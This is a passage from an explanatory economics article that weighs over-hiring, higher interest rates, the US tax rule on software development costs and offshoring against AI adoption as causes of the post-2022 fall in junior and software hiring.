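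Laura Ullrich, who directs economic research at Indeed's Hiring Lab, told CIO Dive that AI did not cause the bust in technology hiring but "might be preventing it from recovering" as fast as it otherwise would. Hill (2026) reviewed new research on graduates in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* and similarly concluded that the evidence for AI's role has become stronger but that the correction in technology hiring still matters.

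Over-hiring explains the fall in junior jobs less well outside technology. The payroll gap for young workers in general hardly changed when the Stanford researchers left out technology firms. The résumé study compared AI adopters with other firms in the same sector. If the adopters were correcting an excess, they should have hired unusually many juniors before 2023, but they had not.

### Higher interest rates

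The US central bank raised its interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by the middle of 2023. Software companies were especially vulnerable because many relied on investors who would wait years for a profit, and higher rates make waiting more expensive. The slump in postings began at about the same time as the rate increases, and the recovery began a few months after the first cuts.

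US job openings had been falling since the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and charts that start in late 2022 leave out that earlier decline. The Swedish economist Lodefalk (2026) describes one widely shared example, in which US share prices rise more than 70% from November 2022 while job openings fall more than 30%, with AI as the suspected cause.

Tucker estimated that interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment to mid-2025. If that applied to the whole 12%, about 9 points would remain. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that AI adopters had not cut staff more than other firms in response to unexpected rate changes between 2015 and 2021. Rates rose far more in 2022 and 2023, though, so the finding may not hold for such a large shock.

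Higher interest rates alone don't explain the gap between young and older workers well, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) argues. But that argument doesn't apply to the overall fall in software postings, and higher rates probably caused much of that fall.

### The tax rule on software costs

Until 2022, US companies could deduct a developer's whole salary from their taxable profit in the year they paid it. Under a 2017 tax law, they then had to spread the cost of developing software over five years, or fifteen if the work was done abroad.

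A company that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers would have had no taxable profit under the old rule. Under the new one, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, because the law treated the spending as if it had begun halfway through the year. At the federal rate of 21%, it would owe $189,000 in tax on the other $900,000. If its spending stayed the same, it could deduct $300,000 in the second year, $500,000 in the third, and the full $1 million by the sixth. The rule therefore caused a large but temporary loss of cash, which was worst for small companies with little profit and few reserves.

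Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States in July 2025, for tax years beginning in 2025. If losing this deduction had been the main cause of the slump, hiring should have dropped most sharply in 2023, when many companies paid their first larger tax bills, and recovered after the summer of 2025. But postings had already been falling for much of 2022 and had started to recover before Congress acted, although some companies may have expected the change.

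The rule also cannot explain why postings for other exposed office jobs fell, or why software's share of postings recovered in countries with different tax laws. It does not explain the loss of junior jobs in particular either, since it treated each dollar of senior and junior developers' pay the same way. It probably made the slump worse at small American software companies, but none of the studies described here estimates by how much.

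### Offshoring

American companies have moved programming to lower-wage countries such as India for decades, and remote work made this easier, because a company that has learned to manage developers in another city over video calls can manage them in another country. Offshoring should mainly affect well-defined tasks that need little contact with customers, which are also the tasks companies give to beginners and the ones AI does best. Its effects by age and occupation are therefore harder to distinguish from AI's than those of the other rival explanations.

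Offshoring explains the long decline in the number of US programmers well, since the decline began many years before generative AI and has not sped up. It explains a sudden break in hiring at the start of 2023 less well, unless companies under pressure to save money all moved work abroad at once. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where people can work from home. Offshoring would produce that pattern, but the pattern also fits the remote-work explanation that the Stanford researchers tested.

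The main studies cannot rule out offshoring as an explanation for the fall in junior employment, because they count only jobs in the United States. If a large software company stopped recruiting graduates in Seattle and hired the same number in Bangalore, the résumé study would show a fall in junior employment. Firms that adopt AI are larger than other firms and more often in technology and professional services, so they are more likely to have offices abroad. They might have moved junior hiring overseas as they adopted AI, and comparing them with smaller firms in the same sector would not correct for that.

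Offshoring also fits Braverman's version of the cost-cutting explanation, in which employers give routine work to whoever will do it most cheaply. AI may encourage offshoring if a less experienced developer abroad with a coding agent can now do work that used to need an expensive developer at home.
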